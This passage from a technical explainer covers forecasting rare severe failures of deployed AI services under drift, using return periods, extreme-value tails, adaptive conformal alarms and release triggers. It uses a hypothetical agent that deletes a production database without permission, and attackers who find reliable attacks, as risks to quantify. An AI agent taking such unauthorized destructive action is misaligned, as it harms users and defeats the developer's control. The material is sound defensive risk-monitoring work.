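where Λ(w) is the expected number of failures up to time w. The exponential is the chance of no failure by then, so the integral is the continuous version of the sum for weekly waits. Both quantities now depend on the starting date, and the ARI is the wait for the first failure instead of a typical gap between failures.

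In the growing example, the continuous wait is 30.3 weeks. Langbein's formula converts this to 30.8 weeks, which agrees with the weekly sum. Dell'Aira and colleagues also tested two made-up flood records in which the rate doubled or halved over 15 years before levelling off. For events with initial intervals from 0.2 to 100 years, the pairs of waiting times lay on Langbein's curve.

They conclude that the formula holds however the rate changes, but their proof covers only very frequent and very rare events. For events in between, a sudden change in the rate can make the formula inaccurate. Suppose failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a week during the first week, and the rate then jumps so high that a failure follows almost at once. The average wait in continuous time is 0.95 weeks, which the formula converts to 1.54. The correct weekly figure is 1.90, because the first failing week is nearly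 always week 2. The formula is a good approximation when drift is gradual and failures are rare, and a developer who has weekly probabilities can calculate the sum directly instead.

### Several kinds of input and clustered failures

Dell'Aira and colleagues also consider records that mix events with different causes, such as floods from snowmelt and floods from rain. If each cause produces events independently, their rates add up:

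1/ARI = 1/ARI₁ + 1/ARI₂

If chat causes a failure every 100 weeks on average and agentic work causes one every 25, the combined interval is 20 weeks.

The same addition works week by week when the rates are changing, which is a good reason to forecast each kind of input separately. Suppose the initial 1% weekly probability is 0.8% from chat, which stays constant, and 0.2% from agentic work, which grows by 10% a week. At first the total grows by only 2% a week. Extending that 2% growth for 52 weeks gives a 60% chance of a failure. Forecasting chat and agentic work separately gives 97%, because agentic work comes to account for nearly all the risk.

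Clustering does change the relationship between T and the ARI. If the variance of the number of failures per week exceeds the mean, Dell'Aira and colleagues replace Langbein's formula with

T = 1 / [1 − (1 + ψ/ARI)^(−1/ψ)]

where ψ measures the extra variance, through variance = mean + ψ × mean². With an average of one failure a week and ψ = 0.8, the return period rises from 1.58 weeks to 1.92, since the same number of failures falls in fewer weeks. This version requires a constant average rate, so it doesn't handle clustering and drift together.

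In their formula, the effect of clustering disappears for rare events because they assume that each event in a cluster has its own independent chance of passing the higher threshold. This may not be true of AI failures. A user who finds a working attack and sends it four times may cause four severe failures. If such bursts come every 100 weeks, there is one severe failure per 25 weeks on average, but the return period is still about 100 weeks.

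### When 1/p is close enough

Calvani and Perona ask how slowly the probability must change for 1/p at the current date to be a reasonable waiting time. They call a process weakly nonstationary if its return period changes by no more than a small amount, a, for each unit of time that passes:

|change in 1/p per week| ≤ a

With a = 0.05, the return period may shorten or lengthen by at most 0.05 weeks each week. For flood-like processes, the approximation differed from the full sum by roughly 5% at this value of a, and by more at larger values. For a steady trend, the error is close to a when a is small.

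The growing example far exceeds this limit. Its return period falls from 100 weeks to 95.2 in one week, almost 100 times the permitted change, and the approximation overstates the true wait more than threefold. For a return period of 100 weeks, the condition allows the probability to grow by only about 0.05% a week, or 2.6% a year. The permitted growth is smaller for rarer failures, at about 0.0005% a week for a return period of 10,000 weeks. Few AI services whose traffic or input mix is visibly changing are likely to meet the condition.

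Calvani and Perona present the approximation as a way to save computing time. In one of their cases, the first 500 terms of the full sum give 73% of the correct waiting time, and the first 1,000 give 97%. But a computer can do a thousand multiplications in a fraction of a second, so the approximation saves little time on a single forecast. The condition is more useful for checking return periods that other people have quoted.

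The trend in that check is an estimate. Calvani and Perona illustrate this with a forecast that gives a probability distribution at each future date, using a much looser limit of a = 1 and an initial return period of 25 years. The central forecast breaks the condition after about 13 years, but at 15 years there is still a small probability that the true trend satisfies it.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

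Rootzén and Katz identify statistical uncertainty as an important practical problem when estimating high levels under change. It affects estimates of probabilities just as much. Suppose the developer knows that the initial probability of failure is exactly 1%, an assumption that understates the real uncertainty, and estimates that it grows by 5% a week with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the growth rate then runs from about 1% to 9% a week.

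| Weekly growth | Expected wait | One failure expected within | Chance of a failure in 52 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60 weeks | 70 weeks | 49% |
| 5% | 31 weeks | 37 weeks | 91% |
| 9% | 23 weeks | 27 weeks | Over 99.9% |

To get a single figure, the developer can average the 52-week probability over random draws of the growth rate, as in a Bayesian forecast. If the growth rate is normally distributed, the average is 86%, below the 91% for the central estimate. The probability can't rise above 100%, so slower growth than expected lowers it by more than faster growth raises it.

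For rarer failures, which matter most, using only the best estimate of the trend understates the risk instead of overstating it. If the probability starts at 0.01% a week instead of 1%, the central estimate gives a 2.3% chance of a failure in 52 weeks, while the average over all growth rates is 2.9%. The interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%.

The same procedure fails for the expected waiting time. In about 0.6% of the draws the growth rate is negative, which makes the wait infinite, and a single infinite value makes the average infinite. The developer could report the median instead, but it would still depend on what happens long after the record ends.

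### What a release decision needs

Two systems with the same expected waiting time can have very different risks over the period a developer plans to use them. A system with a constant 3.2% weekly probability of failure has an expected wait of 31 weeks, the same as the example with growing risk. Its chance of failing in the first ten weeks is 28%, compared with 12% for the system with growing risk. Over 52 weeks, the system with constant risk is less likely to fail, at 82% compared with 91%. A developer that plans to replace the model after ten weeks should therefore prefer the system with growing risk, and one that plans to keep it for a year should prefer the system with constant risk.

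For a severe failure that must not happen even once, the best basis for a decision is therefore the probability that it happens during the service period. The expected number of failures is also useful when harm adds up across failures, and 1/p for the current week can help staff notice that conditions are getting worse.

A return period needs a starting date as well as a length. In the example where the probability of failure grows, the chance of a failure is 40% in the first 26 weeks. If the system gets through those weeks without a failure, the chance rises to 85% in the next 26. A developer that renewed its approval every six months based on the original 40% would underestimate the risk by more than half at the first renewal.

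The forecast also has to state the exposure. If traffic were twice the planned level every week, the chance of a failure within 52 weeks would rise from 91% to 99%. The chance of the rarer failure would roughly double from 2.3%.

A developer must also state the severity threshold for a return period, because the frequencies of milder and more severe failures can change in opposite directions. In one of the two flood examples by Dell'Aira and colleagues, the spread of the annual maxima grew faster than their location, so small floods became less frequent while the largest became more frequent. In a similar situation, a developer that forecast only the milder failures would report an improvement.

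A developer could usefully report that, in the 52 weeks after release, with traffic steady at 10 million inputs a week, an agent has a 2.9% chance of deleting a production database without permission at least once. The 95% interval would be 0.7% to 9.3%, assuming the fitted growth continues all year. If the developer's limit is 5%, the release passes if judged by the average but fails if judged by the upper end of the interval, so the developer needs to decide which figure to use before seeing either.

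## Keeping the estimate current for a deployed system

A forecast starts to go out of date as soon as people use the system. For example, a hypothetical chat service receives 100,000 inputs a week and estimates the elicitation probability of each one. Its developer wants to avoid any input that would draw out a harmful answer more than 70% of the time, because users could share it as a reliable attack. A probability of 70% corresponds to a score of 1.03 on the scale of the straight-line forecast.

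The developer has 40 weekly maxima. For the current week, the fitted GEV distribution has a location of −0.5, a scale of 0.217 and a shape of zero. These values match the earlier straight line, which gives a score of −0.5 at 1 in 100,000 and rises by 0.5 per tenfold increase in inputs (0.5 divided by the natural log of 10 is 0.217). The chance that a week's highest score passes 1.03 is about 0.087%, which comes to 4.4% over 52 weeks. This is below the developer's 5% limit, so the service passes if nothing changes.

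However, agentic tasks have grown from 5% to 10% of the traffic during those 40 weeks, and the developer expects them to reach 30% in another year. Nearly all the high scores come from these tasks. A trend test would probably miss the growth so far, because doubling the number of agentic tasks raises the location by only 0.7 scale units. But the developer can count the tasks instead of estimating a slope. If the share rises steadily from 10% to 30%, its average over the year is double today's share, and the 52-week chance becomes 8.6%.

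The 8.6% figure is still rough. With 40 maxima, the standard error of the scale is about 12%. An error of that size would change the 8.6% to about 3% or 18%, even if the location and shape were exactly right.

### How drift moves the fitted line

The straight-line forecast uses log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of inputs that score above ψ. If every score rises by δ, an input that scores ψ today would have scored ψ − δ before, so the line becomes

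log S = a(ψ − δ) + b

Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a + δ

The forecast therefore rises by δ whatever the number of inputs. In the example, scores rise by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in inputs, so an upward drift of 0.5 has the same effect as ten times the traffic. The score at 1 in 100,000 rises from −0.5 to 0, which raises the elicitation probability from 19% to 37%, the value the old line gave at 1 in a million.

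In general, a drift of δ is equivalent to multiplying the traffic by exp(−aδ), where a is −4.6 in the example. A drift of 0.1 is therefore like having 1.6 times as many inputs. If users started phrasing their agentic requests in a way that raised every score by 0.1, the 52-week chance would rise from 8.6% to 13%.

A change in the input mix moves the line too. If agentic tasks make up a share w of the traffic, then

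S(ψ) = w × S_agentic(ψ) + (1 − w) × S_chat(ψ)

Tripling w triples S where chat contributes almost nothing to the tail. This raises the score at 1 in 100,000 by 0.24 and the corresponding elicitation probability from 19% to 27%.

Drift can also change the slope, which is harder to notice. Suppose the score at 1 in 1,000 stays at −1.5, but scores beyond it now rise by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in rarity instead of 0.5. A test set of 1,000 inputs would look much the same, but the elicitation probability at 1 in a million would rise from 37% to 48%. Schwarzer and Niekum add a term to the forecast error for mismatches between test and deployment inputs. This term is the gap between the two tails at the rarity being forecast, so comparing average scores can't measure it.

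### Reweighting the test inputs

A developer who expects a different input mix can often reuse old test results by giving each input a weight:

weight = forecast share of its kind / share of its kind in the test set

The developer then forecasts the average by multiplying each result by its weight, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the weights. To refit the line, the developer replaces counts with weights. If the highest of 1,000 scores comes from an agentic task with a weight of 3, its estimated survival probability is about 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

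Unequal weights make the test set less informative. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses the same measure for weights that add up to one. The table shows its value for test sets of 1,000 inputs when the developer forecasts an agentic share of 30%.

| Agentic inputs in the test set | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
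| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 692 |
| 10 | 30 | 105 |
| 1 | 300 | 11 |
| 0 | Undefined | None |

The formula has no solution for the last row because it divides by zero. If the developer leaves the missing kind out, the forecast is computed as if the remaining inputs were all of the traffic. Only new tests can fix this, and they are worth running well before the count reaches zero, because the effective sample size describes averages better than tails. The test set with 100 agentic inputs has an effective size of 692, but if only agentic tasks produce high scores, the tail estimate is based on those 100 inputs.

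Reweighting also assumes that each kind of input is as risky as before. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that the standard version requires that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stay the same and that the ratio between the new and old input distributions be known or very accurately estimated. A model update breaks the first condition. If users start giving agents riskier tasks within the same category, the ratio is wrong even though the category shares are right.

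### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their requests because earlier ones failed, while ordinary users change their habits for reasons that have little to do with the system's defences. Past scores therefore partly reflect attempts against defences that the developer has since replaced. A flat trend may only mean that nobody has found a way through yet, which is no reason to expect it to continue. Jones and colleagues restricted their forecasts of misuse to adversaries who don't adapt.

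*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating attackers and changes in the input distribution as an opponent who tries to cause the greatest loss within a defined set of possibilities. The developer then judges the system by the worst case in that set. The developer doesn't have to guess how likely each attack is, but the result depends on which possibilities they thought to include.

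A scenario can be useful even without an estimate of how likely it is. If an attack works 70% of the time and users try it 2,000 times before the developer blocks it, the developer should expect 1,400 harmful answers. Blocking it after 200 tries would reduce this to 140. The developer can use this calculation to set a target for how quickly to respond.

The developer can also work out how unlikely a reliable attack must be for the total risk to stay within the 5% limit. If the invented service holds its agentic share at 10%, ordinary use carries a 4.4% risk over the year, so the chance that an attacker finds a reliable attack must be below about 0.6%. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take nearly 500 comparable years without a successful attack. A limit on what the system can do is more convincing. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever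 an attacker writes, provided the permissions themselves are secure.

### Streaming peaks over threshold

If drift is gradual enough to follow, a developer can update the tail estimate as each score arrives. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm for this called SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold). The user chooses a small probability q, and the algorithm estimates the level z that a new value should exceed with that probability.

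1. Collect about 1,000 values and set a threshold u at their 98th percentile.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution with scale s and shape ξ to the excesses over u. If N of the n values so far exceed u, set z = u + (s/ξ) × [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1].
3. When a new value exceeds z, raise an alarm and leave the value out of the fit.
4. When a new value lies between u and z, add its excess to the others, refit the distribution and recalculate z.
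5. When a new value is below u, add one to n and change nothing else.

If the values are independent and their distribution never changes, the chance of exceeding z should be close to q when the record is long and u is high enough for the generalized Pareto approximation to hold. The method gives no guarantee for a short record.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on network traffic, looking for scans in which an attacker probes many machines for open ports. They measured the share of traffic made up of connection requests in each 50-millisecond window. They calibrated SPOT on the last 1,000 values from one day and ran it on the next day's traffic. With q set to 1 in 10,000, it caught 86% of the malicious traffic with a false positive rate below 4%.

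An AI developer should change step 3 to put alarms back once a person has checked that their scores aren't errors by the judge. Leaving alarms out makes sense when they are intrusions and the aim is to describe normal traffic, but the highest risk scores are the most informative for forecasting severe failures. If the tail is exponential and q is 1 in 1,000, step 3 discards the largest 5% of the excesses, and the average of the rest is about 16% lower than the average of them all.

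A second version, DSPOT, corrects for drift. It subtracts the average of the last d normal values from each new value and runs SPOT on the difference. Adding the average back to SPOT's threshold gives the current alarm level. This works if the whole distribution moves up or down, but it can't correct for a tail that changes on its own. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes DSPOT as only slightly relaxing the requirement that the distribution stay constant.

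DSPOT also keeps old data in its estimate. When Siffer and colleagues ran it on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the alarm level stayed too high in the second half of the record because the algorithm had kept all the large peaks from the first half. In the invented service, old data would make the alarm level too low. If agentic tasks made up 10% of the traffic for 40 weeks and then 30% for ten, their average share would be 14%, and N/n would be less than half the current rate of high scores.

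Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the last k peaks. The count n must then cover the same stretch of time, or the estimated rate of high scores will be too low.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) refits the tail in separate time windows instead. It models the highest 2% of scores in each window and requires at least 30 excesses, so each window needs about 1,500 scores. To prevent sudden jumps, it sets each new threshold to a weighted average of the latest estimate (5%) and the previous threshold (95%), and caps the change at 5% per window. After a lasting shift, the smoothing alone takes 14 windows to move the threshold halfway to its new level. With weekly windows, that is more than three months, which is too slow for a service that changes its model every few weeks.

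These methods also target levels that are less extreme than a severe failure. The spacecraft method aims for a level that 1% of scores exceed. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses peaks over threshold to set alarms on data streams, checks false alarm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. It notes that the method could in principle reach rates below 1/n, where n is the number of calibration scores, but doesn't test this.

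### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any shape for the tail. In its simplest form, it uses past scores to find the level that a new score should exceed with a chosen probability α. This works if the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, but drift violates that condition.

Gibbs and Candès correct for drift by adjusting the probability they use to set the threshold. Call this working probability αₜ, and start it at α. At each step, the method does the following:

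1. Set the threshold at the level that a share αₜ of the past scores exceed.
2. Observe the new score, and record an error of 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Update the working probability: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − error).

Suppose the target α is 5% and the step size γ is 0.005. An exceedance lowers the working probability by 0.475 percentage points, which raises the next threshold. Each score below the threshold raises the working probability by 0.025 points. One exceedance therefore offsets 19 scores below the threshold, which matches the target rate of 1 in 20. A larger γ follows drift faster but makes the threshold less stable.

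The guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, including one that an adversary chooses. After T steps,

|average error − α| ≤ [max(α, 1 − α) + γ] / (γT)

With the values above, the right-hand side is 191/T, so after 100,000 inputs the average error must be within 0.2 percentage points of 5%. For weekly maxima, the bound stays above 100% for the first 190 weeks, so it is not useful for a record of 40 weeks.

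Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method by predicting the volatility of 12 stocks with a target error of 10%. It performed well for all 12, while a fixed working probability clearly failed for at least four. The fixed probability failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

### Tests on AI systems

Later researchers have tried adaptive conformal methods on AI workloads. *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, calibrated a limit on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The limit was meant to cover 90% of cases. When kept fixed, it was too cautious and covered 98.8%, so the adaptive method loosened it, bringing coverage to 90.0%. A developer who uses the method for safety may want to let it tighten a threshold automatically but require a person's approval to loosen one.

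Opoku and Banahene tested whether giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one helps. They used answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and text by GPT-2, arranged into streams whose prompts changed over time. All the adaptive methods reached the target error rate. The similarity weights gave no consistent advantage over a simple window of recent prompts, even in tests designed in advance to favour similarity weighting.

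They also prove that the long-run guarantee holds for any weights, so a developer can't use a good average error rate as evidence that the weights are sensible. The error rate just after a shift is more informative.

Changes to the system can make a calibrated threshold unreliable even if the inputs stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models under 12 configurations. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power. When a threshold was calibrated and tested under the same settings, the results could substantially overstate how well it worked under different ones. A developer who switches to a cheaper configuration after release should therefore calibrate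 again.

There is less evidence for tracking a drifting tail. Schwarzer and Niekum list several uses of extreme value theory in machine learning safety, such as estimating how well neural networks resist adversarial changes, detecting unusual inputs and limiting the worst losses of reinforcement learning agents. They describe these uses for models in training or testing, so the uses don't show whether a time-varying fit would predict failures in deployment.

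Even a tail model that follows drift well covers only failures that its risk score reflects. Dai and colleagues cite a recall of Waymo's vehicles, disclosed in December 2025, over a software issue that could make them pass stopped school buses. A car can pass a stopped bus illegally without nearly hitting anyone, so a developer who tracked only near-collisions might have seen nothing unusual.

### Why a controlled average can still allow a catastrophe

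*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference weaker than the ordinary one, because it holds only on average over the stream. An average error rate of 1% over 1,000 days is consistent with 990 days without errors followed by ten days of only errors.

For a severe failure, the target rate also has to be extremely low. The hypothetical service receives 5.2 million inputs a year, so keeping the yearly chance of a dangerous input below 5% requires an average rate below about 1 in 100 million. With a step size of 0.005, it would take about 20 billion inputs, or nearly 4,000 years of traffic, for the guarantee to ensure that the average was no more than twice this target.

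The method can also meet a low target in a useless way. Suppose the target is 1 in a million and one score exceeds the threshold. The working probability falls below zero, so the method sets an infinite threshold, which no score can exceed. The threshold becomes finite again only after about a million more inputs, which takes ten weeks for this service. During that time, the service has no working alarm, even though the recorded error rate stays on target.

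The method's main limitation is that it relies on errors to adjust the threshold. This is acceptable when an error means that a person reviews one more answer, but a developer can't wait for a catastrophe before adjusting the threshold.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives an infinite threshold whenever the target error rate α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past scores, so 1,000 scores can't support a target below about 1 in 1,000. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) addresses this part of the problem by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores and using the upper end of a confidence interval for the level needed. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the method can split the allowed error equally between the chance that the interval misses the true level and the chance that a new score exceeds that level. The threshold is then the upper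 end of a 99.995% interval for the 1-in-20,000 level.

In simulations, the version they recommend first was cautious enough in nearly every setting. However, with 1,000 past scores and a target of 1 in 100,000, its calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of runs. These problems disappeared with 10,000 scores. When they occur, they fall back on a bootstrap interval, which comes from refitting the tail to many random resamples of the data.

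To allow for drift, the fit can give more weight to recent scores. If a score's weight halves with every eight weeks of age, a long record has an effective length of about 23 weeks. This widens the interval, but the fit still can't account for kinds of input that haven't arrived yet.

### Checking forecasts against later data

A developer can check a forecast by recording a level in advance and counting how often later maxima exceed it. Suppose the forecast gives each month a level that the month's maximum has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. The level can differ from month to month if the risk is drifting. If the forecasts are right and the months are independent, the number of exceedances in 24 months follows a binomial distribution. The chance of four or more is only 3%, so seeing four or more would be good evidence that the forecast is too low.

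A smaller number is weak evidence that the forecast is right, as the table shows.

| True chance of exceedance each month | Expected number in 24 months | Chance of four or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, as forecast | 1.2 | 3% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 74% |

If the true chance were double the forecast, this check would miss the error about four times out of five. Two years without an exceedance wouldn't show that the forecast was too high either, because that would happen 29% of the time even if the forecast were correct.

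Weekly levels give more information than monthly ones. With a 1-in-20 level for each week, the chance of four or more exceedances in 26 weeks is 4% if the forecast is right and 26% if the true rate is double. Six months of weekly data are therefore about as useful as two years of monthly data. Over 104 weeks, the chance of ten or more exceedances is 4% if the forecast is right and 60% if the true rate is double. These figures also assume that exceedances are independent, but one popular attack could cause several in a row.

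Pasche and colleagues ran a longer test on daily flows of the river Aare in Bern. They trained their models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated them on the next ten years and tested them on the following 38. For every level with a target exceedance rate below 5%, their method kept exceedances within the target. But at the most extreme level, 1 in 10,000 days, they expected only 1.4 exceedances in 38 years. A correct level would have a 25% chance of no exceedances, and one that the river exceeded twice as often as intended would still have a 6% chance of none. They also left out the years after 1999 because of a major shift in the data, so the test doesn't show how the method would have performed after that shift.

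The same limit applies to AI. Later data can show that the estimate of a 1-in-20 weekly level is wrong, but the relevant level for the hypothetical service has a weekly chance of less than 1 in 1,000. Checking the more common level supports the estimate of the rarer one only if the tail keeps the same shape beyond the scores that the developer can count.

### When to refit, restrict or retest

Dai and colleagues argue that an AI system should gain autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action decided in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. The table applies these requirements to the invented service. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a real developer would have to set them according to the harm at stake.

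| Signal | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of agentic tasks | 25% above forecast for four weeks | Recalculate the 52-week chance |
| Weekly 1-in-20 level | Four exceedances in 26 weeks | Refit the tail and look for the cause |
| Scores on a fixed set of inputs | Rise of 0.1 beyond sampling noise | Retest the system |
| Model, system prompt, tools, temperature or quantization | Any change | Compare old and new versions on the same inputs |
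| Unfamiliar kind of input | Ten examples in a week | Test that kind separately |
| 52-week chance of a dangerous input | Above 5% | Restrict agentic use or add safeguards |
| Reliable attack | One confirmed case | Block it and search the logs for earlier uses |

Refitting is the right response when the model of the tail is out of date but the system still behaves as it did in testing. If the system itself has changed, old scores may be misleading, so the developer needs new tests before refitting. Neither refitting nor testing reduces the risk, so the cases in the last two rows require immediate action.

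The forecast of 8.6% already sets off the sixth trigger. To get back to 5%, the service could keep the average agentic share at about 11%, or let the share grow and add safeguards that lower every agentic score by about 0.12, equivalent to cutting agentic traffic by a factor of 1.8. The developer would have to confirm the reduction by running the same agentic inputs with and without the safeguards.

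Some alarms will be false. If a service had three independent statistical triggers, each with a 4% chance of a false alarm in six months, at least one would go off by chance in about 12% of six-month periods. Checking a rolling 26-week count every week adds more false alarms. A developer can accept more of them when the response is only to recalculate a forecast, but should require stronger evidence before shutting down a feature that people depend on. If a failure must not happen even once, though, a restriction may be justified while the evidence is still weak, because the evidence could remain statistically insignificant until the failure happens.
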